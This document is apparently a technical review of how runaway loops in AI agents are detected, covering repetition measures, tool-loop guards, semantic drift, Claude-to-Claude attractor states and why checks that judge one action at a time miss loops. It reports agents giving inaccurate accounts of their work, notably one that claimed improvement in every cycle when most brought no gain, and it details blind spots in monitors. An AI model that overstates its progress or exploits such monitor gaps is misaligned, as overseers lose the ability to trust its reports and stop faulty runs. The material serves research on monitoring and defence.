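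All eight models date from 2024. The procedure favoured repetition because, in each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which leaves less to chance than ordinary sampling. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Geng and colleagues provide a partial replication. They tested four models, most of them from the same generation, on 150 opening sentences from each of three collections. When the model always chose the most probable token, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. With ordinary sampling, they kept changing for much longer. In runs of 500 rounds with GPT-4o-mini, 66 to 76 per cent of chains, depending on the collection, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Only 5 to 11 per cent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

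These two findings may be compatible, because the measures differ in strictness. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as a repeat only if it matches exactly. A chain that moves between two families of near-identical sentences would look varied by that measure and periodic by Wang's. Geng and colleagues' similarity scores don't show whether this happened, because they compare each sentence with the previous one and the first, but not with the one two rounds earlier.

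There is little evidence on newer models. When Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with the more recent DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences still recurred. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) applies the same framework to programs that a language model repeatedly mutates. Neither Wang nor Geng tested the strongest models of 2026, so the values of τ illustrate the measure better than they estimate how often current agents oscillate.

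### Repeated actions in working systems

Software for agents mostly uses strict tests for repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that computes an MD5 fingerprint of each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints, and reacts when the same one appears three times among them.

OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Flux, has a simpler guard that compares each call only with the one before, according to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*. After the third identical call in a row, the software adds a note telling the model to change its approach, and at the 20th it ends the turn. Any different call resets the count.

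In an A-B-A-B loop of tool calls, OpenClaw's count therefore never passes 1, and the guard never triggers. OpenDev's window contains three A calls by call 5. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, from July 2026, included a detector for alternation between two calls. It was off by default, and the developers considered it rarely necessary for flagship models. They have since retired it.

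In a test by government institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*) gave cybersecurity tasks to two openly released models, which they call E and F. They counted runs in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row and, separately, runs in which the word overlap between successive pieces of its reasoning exceeded 75 per cent.

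| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Reasoning overlap above 75% | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs on the Cybench tasks that hit the token limit | about 81% | 19% |

Repeated calls and repeated reasoning don't always occur together. Model F repeated calls in 12.4 per cent of runs but repeated its reasoning in only 3.6 per cent. So in at least 8.8 per cent of runs, it repeated calls without repeating its reasoning. A monitor that checks only the reasoning for repetition would miss these runs.

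Model E's repetition also used many tokens. It usually continued until it reached the token limit, while Model F tended to give up. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely increased Model E's successes on Cybench.

Newer models repeat actions too. *DeLoop* counts a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. On the CodeGym benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 34.0 per cent of runs when it could see its full history, and in 47.1 per cent when the software replaced older history with a summary.

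Forgetting explains much of this rise. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers took 300 histories and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of attempts with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. Repeats are therefore most likely just after the software condenses a conversation. OpenClaw's July version included a guard that ended the run if, just after this happened, the agent made three identical calls with identical results.

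A guard against repeated calls can also hide a loop from the monitor. *DeLoop* tested a guard that returned the earlier result instead of running the call again. Qwen3-8B still requested an already executed call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the guard (69.8 per cent). A log of executed calls would contain no repeats, so the monitor should count the calls the model requests.

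### Repetition without a fault

As an example of repetitive action, Seah and colleagues cite a run in which the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. That looks like a command from a text adventure, where walking north three times can take a player to three different places. Their rule compares only calls, so it can't detect whether anything changed.

*DeLoop* compares results as well as calls because a repeated call can return new information. Across 13,504 steps by Qwen3-8B, 24.9 per cent repeated an earlier call and got the same result, and another 10.6 per cent repeated a call but got a new one. A rule based on the call alone would therefore treat about three in ten repeated calls as faults even though they returned new information. OpenHands, another platform for coding agents, also compares results and treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times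 in a row.

Polling is harder to judge because even the result can stay the same for good reasons. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute job and checks on it every 30 seconds. It gets about 20 identical answers that the job is still running, and the OpenHands rule would flag the agent as stuck after the fourth. OpenClaw avoids this by exempting tools that normally wait or poll. But then an agent can check on a crashed job forever without triggering the guard if the answer never changes. A time limit based on the job's normal duration would work better, such as 30 minutes for a job that normally takes ten.

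Results can also differ in ways that don't matter. If every result contains the time or a process number, no two are identical, and a rule that requires identical results never triggers. OpenClaw's July version therefore left out details such as the duration and process number before comparing the results of commands.

A healthy OpenClaw agent can make the same check 48 times a day, because a heartbeat wakes it every half hour. The July version kept a separate history for each run, so it did not count these checks together. This avoids false alarms but hides any loop that continues from one heartbeat to the next, as Flux's scheduled job did.

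Coding agents also have good reason to run the same tests after every change to a program, and the same test may fail each time while the program improves. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for the working habits of coding agents, counts similar calls as duplicates only if nothing substantial changed in between. It exempts test reruns, commands whose output depends on the time, and deliberate batch work. A monitor can approximate this by resetting its count whenever the agent edits a file. But two agents that keep undoing each other's edits would also reset the count every time, so the monitor needs a separate lag-2 check on edits.

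### New words, old results

An agent can keep searching for the same thing without ever repeating a query exactly. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined agents that looked up facts about lists of items, and found that 40 per cent of the look-ups involved more than one web search. Models often reissued a search with only minor changes in wording. Qwen did this most, at a rate of 19 per cent on one dataset and 31 per cent on another. The researchers used language models to decide whether two queries were the same search, because a simple comparison of words would not be enough.

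Search results are easier to compare than the wording of queries, because a document keeps the same address whichever query finds it. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a research agent that received ten documents per search. All ten were new at the first search, 7.6 on average at the second and 6.6 at the third. From the eighth search on, an average of 3.9 were new.

A monitor can track the share of results that the agent has not seen before. If "affordable accommodation in Oslo" returns the same ten pages as "cheap hotels in Oslo", the share is zero, however differently the two queries are worded. The averages from *ITER* show that this share normally falls as an agent keeps searching, so an alarm at the eighth search needs a threshold well below 39 per cent.

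A low share of new results doesn't prove a fault. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) studied more than 14 million real search requests from agents. In one type of session, repetition rose to 42.68 per cent by the ninth step. The logs don't contain the agents' goals or final answers, so the researchers could not tell whether an agent was stuck or checking a fact.

Variety is not a sign of progress either. Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of distinct tool calls rose by about 142 per cent, while the average score fell by about 39 per cent. Judged by repetition alone, the agent would have appeared to be improving.

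### Cycles longer than the window

Limiting the comparison to recent calls also limits the length of the cycles a detector can find. If a rule needs c appearances of the same call within the last W calls, and the call appears once per cycle, the longest detectable cycle has

p ≤ (W − 1)/(c − 1)

steps. For OpenDev, with W = 20 and c = 3, that gives 9.5, so the detector finds cycles of up to nine calls. An agent that rereads the same ten files in order, over and over, never triggers it, because any 20 successive calls contain each file only twice.

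Requiring fewer appearances helps somewhat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) defines a loop as the return of the same action hash within a window. With a 20-call window, that rule would catch the ten-file cycle at the first repeated file, but it would also flag an agent that simply opens a file twice.

Another approach, described in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), is to compare whole stretches of actions. The detector turns each action into 36 numbers and compares stretches of three, five and eight actions. It reports a loop when the last three stretches of the same length are all close to each other. Unlike a hash, this tolerates small differences. But if the stretches lie end to end, a cycle lines up with them only if its length divides three, five or eight. Cycles of six or seven actions would not line up, and neither would the ten-file cycle.

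*DeLoop* compares each step with the whole run so far, so it detects exact cycles of any length. This takes little memory because hashes are small, but harmless repeats accumulate over a long run. An agent that lists its changed files every 50 calls would do so for the third time by call 101, and may well get the same list each time.

A monitor can avoid this problem by measuring the share of recent steps that repeat both a call and its result from anywhere earlier in the run. In the ten-file cycle, every call after the first pass is a repeat, so the share among the last 50 calls reaches 100 per cent after 60 calls. For the agent that lists its files every 50 calls, the share stays at about 2 per cent. A longer cycle only delays the alarm, because a cycle of 200 calls has to run once in full before its first repeat.

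## Semantic drift

A monitor can compare embeddings to detect when an answer recurs in different words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1, the result is 0.8.

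### Three measures of drift

Semantic drift is the change in meaning of a loop's text. If e(t) is the embedding of the text at step t, and s is a similarity such as the cosine, then

local drift = 1 − s(e(t), e(t−1))

global drift = 1 − s(e(t), e(0))

Local drift is the change since the previous step, and global drift is the change since the start. Tacheny reports similarity instead of drift, so a high number means little drift.

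Dispersion shows how widely a set of texts, E, scatters around its centre:

dispersion(E) = the largest value of 1 − s(e, c) for any e in E

The centre c is the average of the vectors in E, rescaled to length 1.

If the vectors had only two entries and each step of a loop turned the vector by 30 degrees, local drift would be 1 − cos 30°, or 0.13, at every step. Global drift would be 0.13 after one step, 0.50 after two and 1.00 after three. The subject can therefore change completely without any large step. The dispersion of the first three vectors is only 0.13, because the middle one is the centre and the other two are each 30 degrees from it.

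### Regimes and clusters

Tacheny sorts loops into three regimes based on clusters, which are stretches of successive texts with similar meanings. A contractive loop eventually stays in a single cluster. An oscillatory loop alternates among a finite set of clusters. An exploratory loop keeps moving and never settles in any.

A program builds the clusters one text at a time. It adds a text to the current cluster if its similarity to the previous text is at least λ = 0.8 and the cluster's dispersion stays below a limit ρ. Otherwise it sets the text aside as an outlier. It closes the cluster after more than κ = 2 outliers in a row. Tacheny tried three values of ρ, from a tight 0.1 to a loose 0.3.

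### One sentence, two prompts

The experiment used deepseek-r1:8b, a model with 8 billion parameters. Both loops started from "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 iterations, with each output replacing the previous input. One loop used a prompt to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. The other used a prompt to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

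| | Rewrite | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Local similarity | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Global similarity | near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters | 5, 2 or 1, depending on ρ | none |
| Regime | contractive | exploratory |

With ρ = 0.2, the rewriting loop had one cluster up to step 18 and another from step 21 to the end. Tacheny reads the fall in dispersion from 0.18 to 0.15 as a sign of convergence. But with ρ = 0.1, the five clusters have dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, so the last two are the loosest. They are also the longest, which gives them more chances to include a text far from the centre, so we can't tell from these figures whether the loop was still contracting.

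With one run per prompt, the experiment shows that such curves can occur but not how often. The gap between the two loops is probably too large to be due to chance, but the instructions nearly guarantee it, since one is to keep the same meaning and the other is to produce the opposite. The experiment mainly confirms that the embeddings reflect this difference in meaning. Tacheny also concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the regime, but a test of a single model can't establish that.

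In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extend a text for 30 steps and sorted the end states into clusters by their embeddings. Two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, purely because the model picks its words partly at random. Details such as the number of clusters could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

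### An oscillation that the cluster test misses

The negating loop in Tacheny's paper clearly alternates, although Tacheny found no oscillatory loop. The paper prints every text, and from step 20 to step 50, the even-numbered texts all describe reality as subjective, fluid or chaotic, while the odd-numbered texts all describe it as fixed, objective or orderly. Tacheny also mentions continuous oscillation between opposing philosophical positions when commenting on the texts.

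The cluster test can't detect a loop that alternates between two opposite claims (A-B-A-B), because it compares each text with the one before. Neighbouring texts contradict each other and their similarity stays below 0.8, so no cluster forms. The test counts a loop as oscillatory only if it stays in one cluster for several steps before moving to the next, so it classes this one as exploratory.

Comparing texts two steps apart shows the pattern even without embeddings. The text describes reality as "merely a subjective interpretation" at step 36, "a fixed, objective reality" at step 37, and "merely a subjective construct" at step 38. The word overlap is 0.33 between steps 36 and 38, but only 0.12 between 36 and 37 and 0.08 between 37 and 38. A lag-2 similarity of the embeddings would be a better test, but Tacheny doesn't report one.

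### Steady meaning, alternating words

From step 3 to step 13, Tacheny's rewriting loop alternates between the phrases "bridge cultural divides" in odd-numbered steps and "transcend cultural boundaries" in even-numbered ones. The table shows four of these steps. Wang and colleagues likewise found that repeated paraphrases return every second round. The loop seems to contradict their finding partly because of the choice of measure.

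| Step | Phrase | Word overlap with previous step | Word overlap with two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | power to bridge cultural divides | – | – |
| 10 | ability to transcend cultural boundaries | 0.30 | – |
| 11 | power to bridge cultural divides | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 12 | ability to transcend cultural boundaries | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the embeddings barely change, and the local similarity stays at 0.82 or higher throughout. The loop can correctly be described as a two-step cycle or as staying in one place, depending on whether we measure its words or its meaning. Either way, it produces little that is new.

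The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results. Tacheny's alternation stops at step 14, returns from step 18 to step 24, and then fades, while the cycles Wang and colleagues found persisted. Wang and colleagues used a sampling rule that favoured repetition, whereas Tacheny accepted whatever the model produced at a fairly random temperature of 0.8. The models and prompts also differed. Separating these causes would require running the same loops under both sampling rules and computing both measures on each.

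### Drift has a ceiling

Tacheny defines an exploratory loop's movement as unbounded or aperiodic. It can't be unbounded, because the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two of them is

√(2 − 2 cos(u, v))

which is 1.41 for vectors at a right angle and never more than 2. Tacheny puts successive texts of the negating loop about 1.0 apart, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5.

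The growth template doesn't suit global drift, which can't exceed 2, for the same reason it doesn't suit the share of failed tool calls. Global drift can also fall when the loop hasn't slowed down. In the example with 30-degree turns, it reaches 2 after six steps and returns to 0 after twelve. The sum of local drift has no maximum, but it also rises forever in a loop that alternates between two texts.

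A better definition of endless drift asks whether the loop keeps producing texts unlike any before:

novelty(t) = 1 − the highest similarity between e(t) and any earlier e(i)

G[0,T] ( novelty(t) > v )

where v is the smallest difference that counts as new. In the turning example, novelty is 0.13 for the first eleven steps and 0 from the twelfth. In the negating loop it would probably fall as well, since later texts resemble those from two steps earlier. The computation is cheap, because even 1,000 texts require only about 500,000 comparisons.

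### The sign problem

Neither high nor low semantic drift is bad in itself, because useful and useless loops can both have either. This differs from token use and spending, where higher values are worse because they cost more.

| | Task advances | Task does not advance |
|---|---|---|
| Little drift | an agent fills in a long form, one row at a time | two agents keep thanking each other |
| Much drift | a research agent works through a list of topics | two agents wander from subject to subject |

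An alarm on high drift would stop the research agent and miss the agents that thank each other, while an alarm on low drift would stop the form-filling agent and miss the wandering ones. Global drift has the same problem over long runs, as the relay that grew into a project shows. A stable meaning also isn't necessarily correct. Kaplanski points out that a false claim that a loop keeps repeating is perfectly stable in embedding space.

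Semantic drift does not show whether a loop is still useful, so neither does a robustness value computed from it. A search that rewards high drift would find loops that change the subject, and one that rewards low drift would find loops that repeat themselves.

### Stopping when drafts stop changing

Low drift is a reasonable reason to stop when the task is narrow, such as revising one answer. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this on a Writer that drafts an answer and a Critic that comments on it. The loop stops when the cosine distance between successive drafts (the local drift) is below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six rounds at most.

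Both agents ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model and answered questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Shrivastava set the thresholds on 20 questions and tested them on 60 others. The loop ran once per question for all six rounds, and every stopping rule then chose from the same drafts, so differences between the rules can't come from random variation in the drafts. A language model scored each draft's quality from 0 to 1.

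| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low drift | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Low drift, Critic's approval or no gain in quality | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after the first draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |

The drift rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. The combined rule used many tokens because a model had to judge every draft. The Critic's approval never ended a loop early, so without the limit of six rounds these loops might have run much longer.

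A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the drift rule at about the same quality. The drift rule needs two distances, so it can act after three rounds at the earliest. The first draft scored best. The questions had short answers, which left little to improve, so the test is weak evidence about long documents. Choosing the best draft for each question in hindsight would have raised the score by 0.115, but no rule identified that draft.

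For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the drafts developed like this:

| Round | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The loop has converged in meaning, and the rule stops it after round 4, but it is diverging in length. The word count grows by factors of 5.13, 1.34 and 1.47, so with g = 0.25 the growth formula is true with a robustness value of about 0.09. Both variables are needed to see that the answer was getting longer without changing much in substance.

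The distances tend to fall from round to round, but in about 95 per cent of the loops they rose at least once. An earlier version of the project included the claim that, mathematically, each revision must bring the drafts closer to a fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because it lacked a proof, and now guarantees only that the loop stops, which it must do after six rounds at most.

### Claude talking to Claude

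Conversations drift further when the agents have no task. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on testing before release, describes conversations between two copies of the model given open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this and calls it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that the conversations tend to move towards.

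The evidence consists of word counts and transcripts. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Drift measures would probably give different results at different stages. Global drift rises as the subject moves from greetings to the cosmos. Local drift is small once both copies of the model are sending folded-hands emojis and the word "silence", so a monitor that tracks only local drift would report stability when the messages have the least content.

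The cosine is also undefined if an embedding model returns a vector of zeros for an empty message. Shrivastava's program sets the distance to 1 in this case so that an empty message can't make it stop a loop by mistake, but two agents exchanging empty messages would then appear to change the subject at every step.

The copies could not end the conversation. When Anthropic let them, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13 per cent of the interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

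Such conversations end differently with newer Claude models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports results from 200 conversations per model. The bliss state appeared in 32 per cent of those with Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation on. Instead, 66 per cent of conversations with Sonnet 4.6 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.6 collapsed into exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Embeddings would place those messages close together, as they would the messages in a focused discussion of one subject.

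### Other models and mixed pairs

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes open-ended, 60-message conversations between copies of the same model. Four of the seven models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B) settled in the bliss state within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

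The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the state had disappeared by the 4.5 generation. Different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. Anthropic describes long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model label each stage and counted any "spiritual/meditative convergence". The prompts also differed. Anyone who uses such a state as an alarm would have to settle on one definition before comparing rates.

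The drift also had no obvious harmful effect in the tests. After the conversations, models that had room to improve gave a larger share of safe answers to dangerous requests. The increase was larger after conversations that reached the bliss state, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, so the bliss state may not be the cause of the difference.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its texts started in a region of embedding space common to all the models and moved towards a region typical of that model. The pattern persisted when neither side had to defend a position, and in repeated runs of selected debates. The model may therefore influence where in embedding space a loop settles, even if the prompt determines whether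 it settles, as Tacheny argues.

The separation between these regions is less certain. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour, then divide it by the model's own spread. They treat any score above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identically distributed end points would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that, between 1.50 and 1.84. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

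When two different models debated, their texts usually ended closer together than the texts from their separate self-debates, by 23.6 per cent on average. The reduction in distance was 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. A baseline for normal drift therefore has to come from the same pair of models. Similar texts also don't necessarily indicate agreement. Ko and Geiping note that Grok's texts became similar to its opponent's while the two sides kept their opposing positions.

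### The embedding model and the text it reads

Changing the embedding model can change every drift value. Many embedding models produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy), so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Suppose unrelated texts average 0.7 in one embedding model and 0.1 in another. A threshold of 0.8 is then a third of the way from unrelated to identical in the first model and more than three quarters of the way in the second. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) notes that a threshold learned for one embedding model may not transfer to another.

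Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate cosines against people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. Isotonic regression, a statistical method, fits a curve from cosines to ratings that never falls as the cosine rises. On the resulting scale, at least 95 per cent of the pairs that people consider very similar score above 0.65. Tacheny's threshold of 0.8 is stricter and may reject some of them. The ratings are for single sentences, so it is unclear how well the curve fits long messages, tool results or code.

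Tacheny argues that the regimes would be the same with raw cosines because the curve preserves order. This holds if one also converts the thresholds to raw cosines, but not if one keeps the threshold at 0.8. The argument doesn't extend to other embedding models, which can rank the same pairs differently, and Tacheny tested only one model. Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern of end regions with an alternative embedding, which gives some support to the broad pattern but not to any particular threshold.

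The monitor also needs a rule for which text to embed. Kaplanski compared the latest output (600 characters), the last three outputs, and the last 4,000 characters of the conversation, and found that the choice affects the results. Much of the effect comes from overlap between successive windows. If each step adds 600 characters, two successive windows of 4,000 characters share 85 per cent of their text, so local drift stays low even when the newest message is about something else. Embedding only the latest message shows a change of subject immediately, but it also makes a single apology or error report look like one.

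The amount of history the software keeps also affects drift. Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens of other text into running loops to push them off course. When the software kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36 per cent of the loops ended outside their original cluster. When it kept the full history, about half did, because the inserted text remained in the model's context. A drift threshold tuned on one memory setting may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

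## How a runaway loop passes when every action is well-formed

Suppose an agent has permission to send payment reminders. A fault makes it send the same customer 400 reminders in one night. Each reminder, judged alone, is valid, permitted and plausible, so a guard that approves every tool call separately has no reason to refuse the 400th. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Many checks on agents judge one action at a time.
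2. A check without memory that passes an action once passes it any number of times.
3. The harm of a runaway loop lies in the number of its actions, their order or their joint effect.
4. Therefore, such checks cannot detect a runaway loop.

### Checks that judge one action

Access control, which gives each agent a list of permitted kinds of action, is the simplest check without memory. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write it as a function that returns the probability that an action breaks a rule:

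π(A, P, s, Σ) = 0 if the type of s is on A's list, and 1 otherwise

Here A is the agent, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far in the task), s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The right-hand side uses neither P nor Σ, so the 400th reminder gets the same result as the first.

A check can make up for its lack of memory by reading the state of the outside world. A payment service refuses a transfer once the account is empty because the balance reflects all earlier transfers. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that tests agents' actions against formal rules, uses "well-formed" in a narrower sense than here and treats permission as a separate question. Permission may depend on earlier actions, or on whether the agent has already attempted the same operation.

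A language-model guard doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. If it wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless-looking actions at random, it has a 63 per cent chance of refusing at least one of 100 repeated actions in a loop. The chance is the same for a healthy run of 100 steps, so these refusals don't help to distinguish a loop from a healthy run.

There is no good count of how many guards lack memory. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) describe today's runtime guards as judging each action separately, with no memory of earlier ones. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for guards that follow a whole sequence of actions, notes that existing guards typically process each decision independently. The best numbers concern the rules that people write for agents. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64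 popular software projects. A program can check 29 per cent of them against a single event, such as one command, and 38 per cent against the contents of a file. Another 17 per cent concern reasoning or style. The remaining 16 per cent require a memory of earlier events.

Even those 16 per cent would rarely stop a loop. Zheng and colleagues sort them into four patterns: the order of steps, consistency between files, checklists for releases, and rules of the form "if you change this, also update that". None of these limits how often something may happen. An agent that repeatedly runs the tests and commits its changes obeys the rule "run tests before committing" every time.

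The premise about harm is easiest to support when the harm comes from the number of actions. Khan (2026) used public bug reports to catalogue 63 incidents of overspending by agents in *Token Budgets*, and describes retries that cost a few cents each but add up to thousands of dollars. At 5 cents a retry, a loss of $2,000 takes 40,000 retries, none of which looks expensive by itself. The catalogue can't show how common such losses are, because it contains only reported cases.

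In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent is allowed to read a database and to send emails outside the company, but sending an email after reading the database can leak confidential data. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Each change passes its local check, but together the changes violate the recovery time requirement.

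A person who reviewed these actions one by one would probably approve them too. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that are valid, sensible and approved by the user but still break company policy, because the agent can't see the relevant facts when it decides. Those facts can include the session's history.

The argument covers only runaway loops in which each action is harmless on its own. If an agent orders a $10,000 server in each round, a price limit on each order stops the loop in the first round.

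### Giving the check a counter

The argument no longer applies once a check has memory, and a simple counter provides that. Kaptein and colleagues include a rule whose score rises in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 1 at a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 200 steps, the score is 0.25 at step 50. The software only needs to store the current count, so it doesn't have to reread the path. A count in the shared record Σ could cover several agents.

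Khan tested how well counters enforce a spending limit. With a single agent, a four-line counter kept spending within the limit in all 30 runs. With several child agents, all 30 runs overspent when the counter had no lock, and none of the 30 runs with a lock did. A lock lets only one agent at a time read and update the counter. Suppose there is no lock, $1 is left, and two agents each try to spend 80 cents. If both read the counter before either updates it, both go ahead and together spend $1.60.

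A strict limit also requires an estimate of each call's cost before the call runs. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, so the limit could block calls that the budget would have covered. Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to allow for, because the usual limit on output length doesn't cap them.

The counter also needs to cover all the agents in a run. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a token limit for single model calls. This limit did not cap the total when one agent started several layers of others. A limit of 50,000 tokens per call still allows 50 million tokens in 1,000 calls. A newer budget covers all agents in a session and stops them when it runs out.

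A counter therefore stops runaway loops only in the actions it counts. A limit on payments doesn't stop a loop that sends emails. Any limit also has to be high enough for the largest legitimate task, so a loop in a small task can waste a great deal before reaching it.

### Giving the whole run to a judge

Another way to add memory is to have a language model read the whole record and decide whether the run is still making progress, so that nobody has to choose a variable in advance. However, the model can only use what the record contains. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much this matters.

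Park and Choi were motivated by a loop of agents that worked on a consumer website for about six weeks and evaluated its own cycles. It evaluated 57 of its 61 cycles and accepted all 57, because its criterion was whether a cycle had produced a new way of analysing the situation. Meanwhile, visitors, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The loop detected this stagnation, but even that finding could count as new analysis. After an outside check on real results replaced the loop's own evaluation, the next cycles turned from analysis to releasing changes. Park and Choi don't treat this single case as evidence of a cause.

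In their controlled experiment, an agent edited a small website to get more sign-ups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. The agent had no access to the simulator. After each cycle, an evaluator accepted or rejected the agent's change, and the software undid rejected changes.

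Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first accepted the agent's own report without checking it. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Park and Choi told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned it that decorative edits can reduce sign-ups. The third was a program that accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles.

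| | Agent's own report | Stronger model | Simulated sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of accepted changes without a gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Share of changes without a gain that it accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of improvements that it accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Average sign-ups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

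The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of those cycles brought no gain. The zeros in the last column follow from that evaluator's rule, so only the other two columns contain findings.

The stronger model accepted a restyled page header with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected changes that would have added 7, 15 and 16 sign-ups. It accepted 63 per cent of the improvements and 40 per cent of the other changes, but there were only 18 changes in total. A judge that picked nine of them at random would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time, so we can't tell whether the model had any skill at this task.

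The same stronger model judged every cycle correctly on a second task, where success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. It was therefore probably not just a poor judge. On the first task it lacked the relevant facts, because the files don't show how visitors will react. The agent's own report was still unreliable on the second task, and half of the changes accepted on that basis brought no gain.

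Park and Choi also checked whether the outside evaluator's advantage came from telling the agent the number of sign-ups. When the agent learned only whether its change had passed, the runs ended at 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. The benefit seems to come mainly from the check itself, although three runs are too few to rule out a smaller effect from seeing the numbers.

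The experiment used one agent model, and the size of the errors depends on weights that the researchers chose for the simulator. They also revised their main measure to include harmful changes. The draft plan counted only accepted changes with an effect of exactly zero, and by that measure all three evaluators scored zero on the first task, because every accepted change without a gain had made the site worse. The revision makes sense, but it is another reason to treat the percentages as preliminary. The result also doesn't show that a judge would miss a loop whose failure is visible in the record.

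### Stagnation scores

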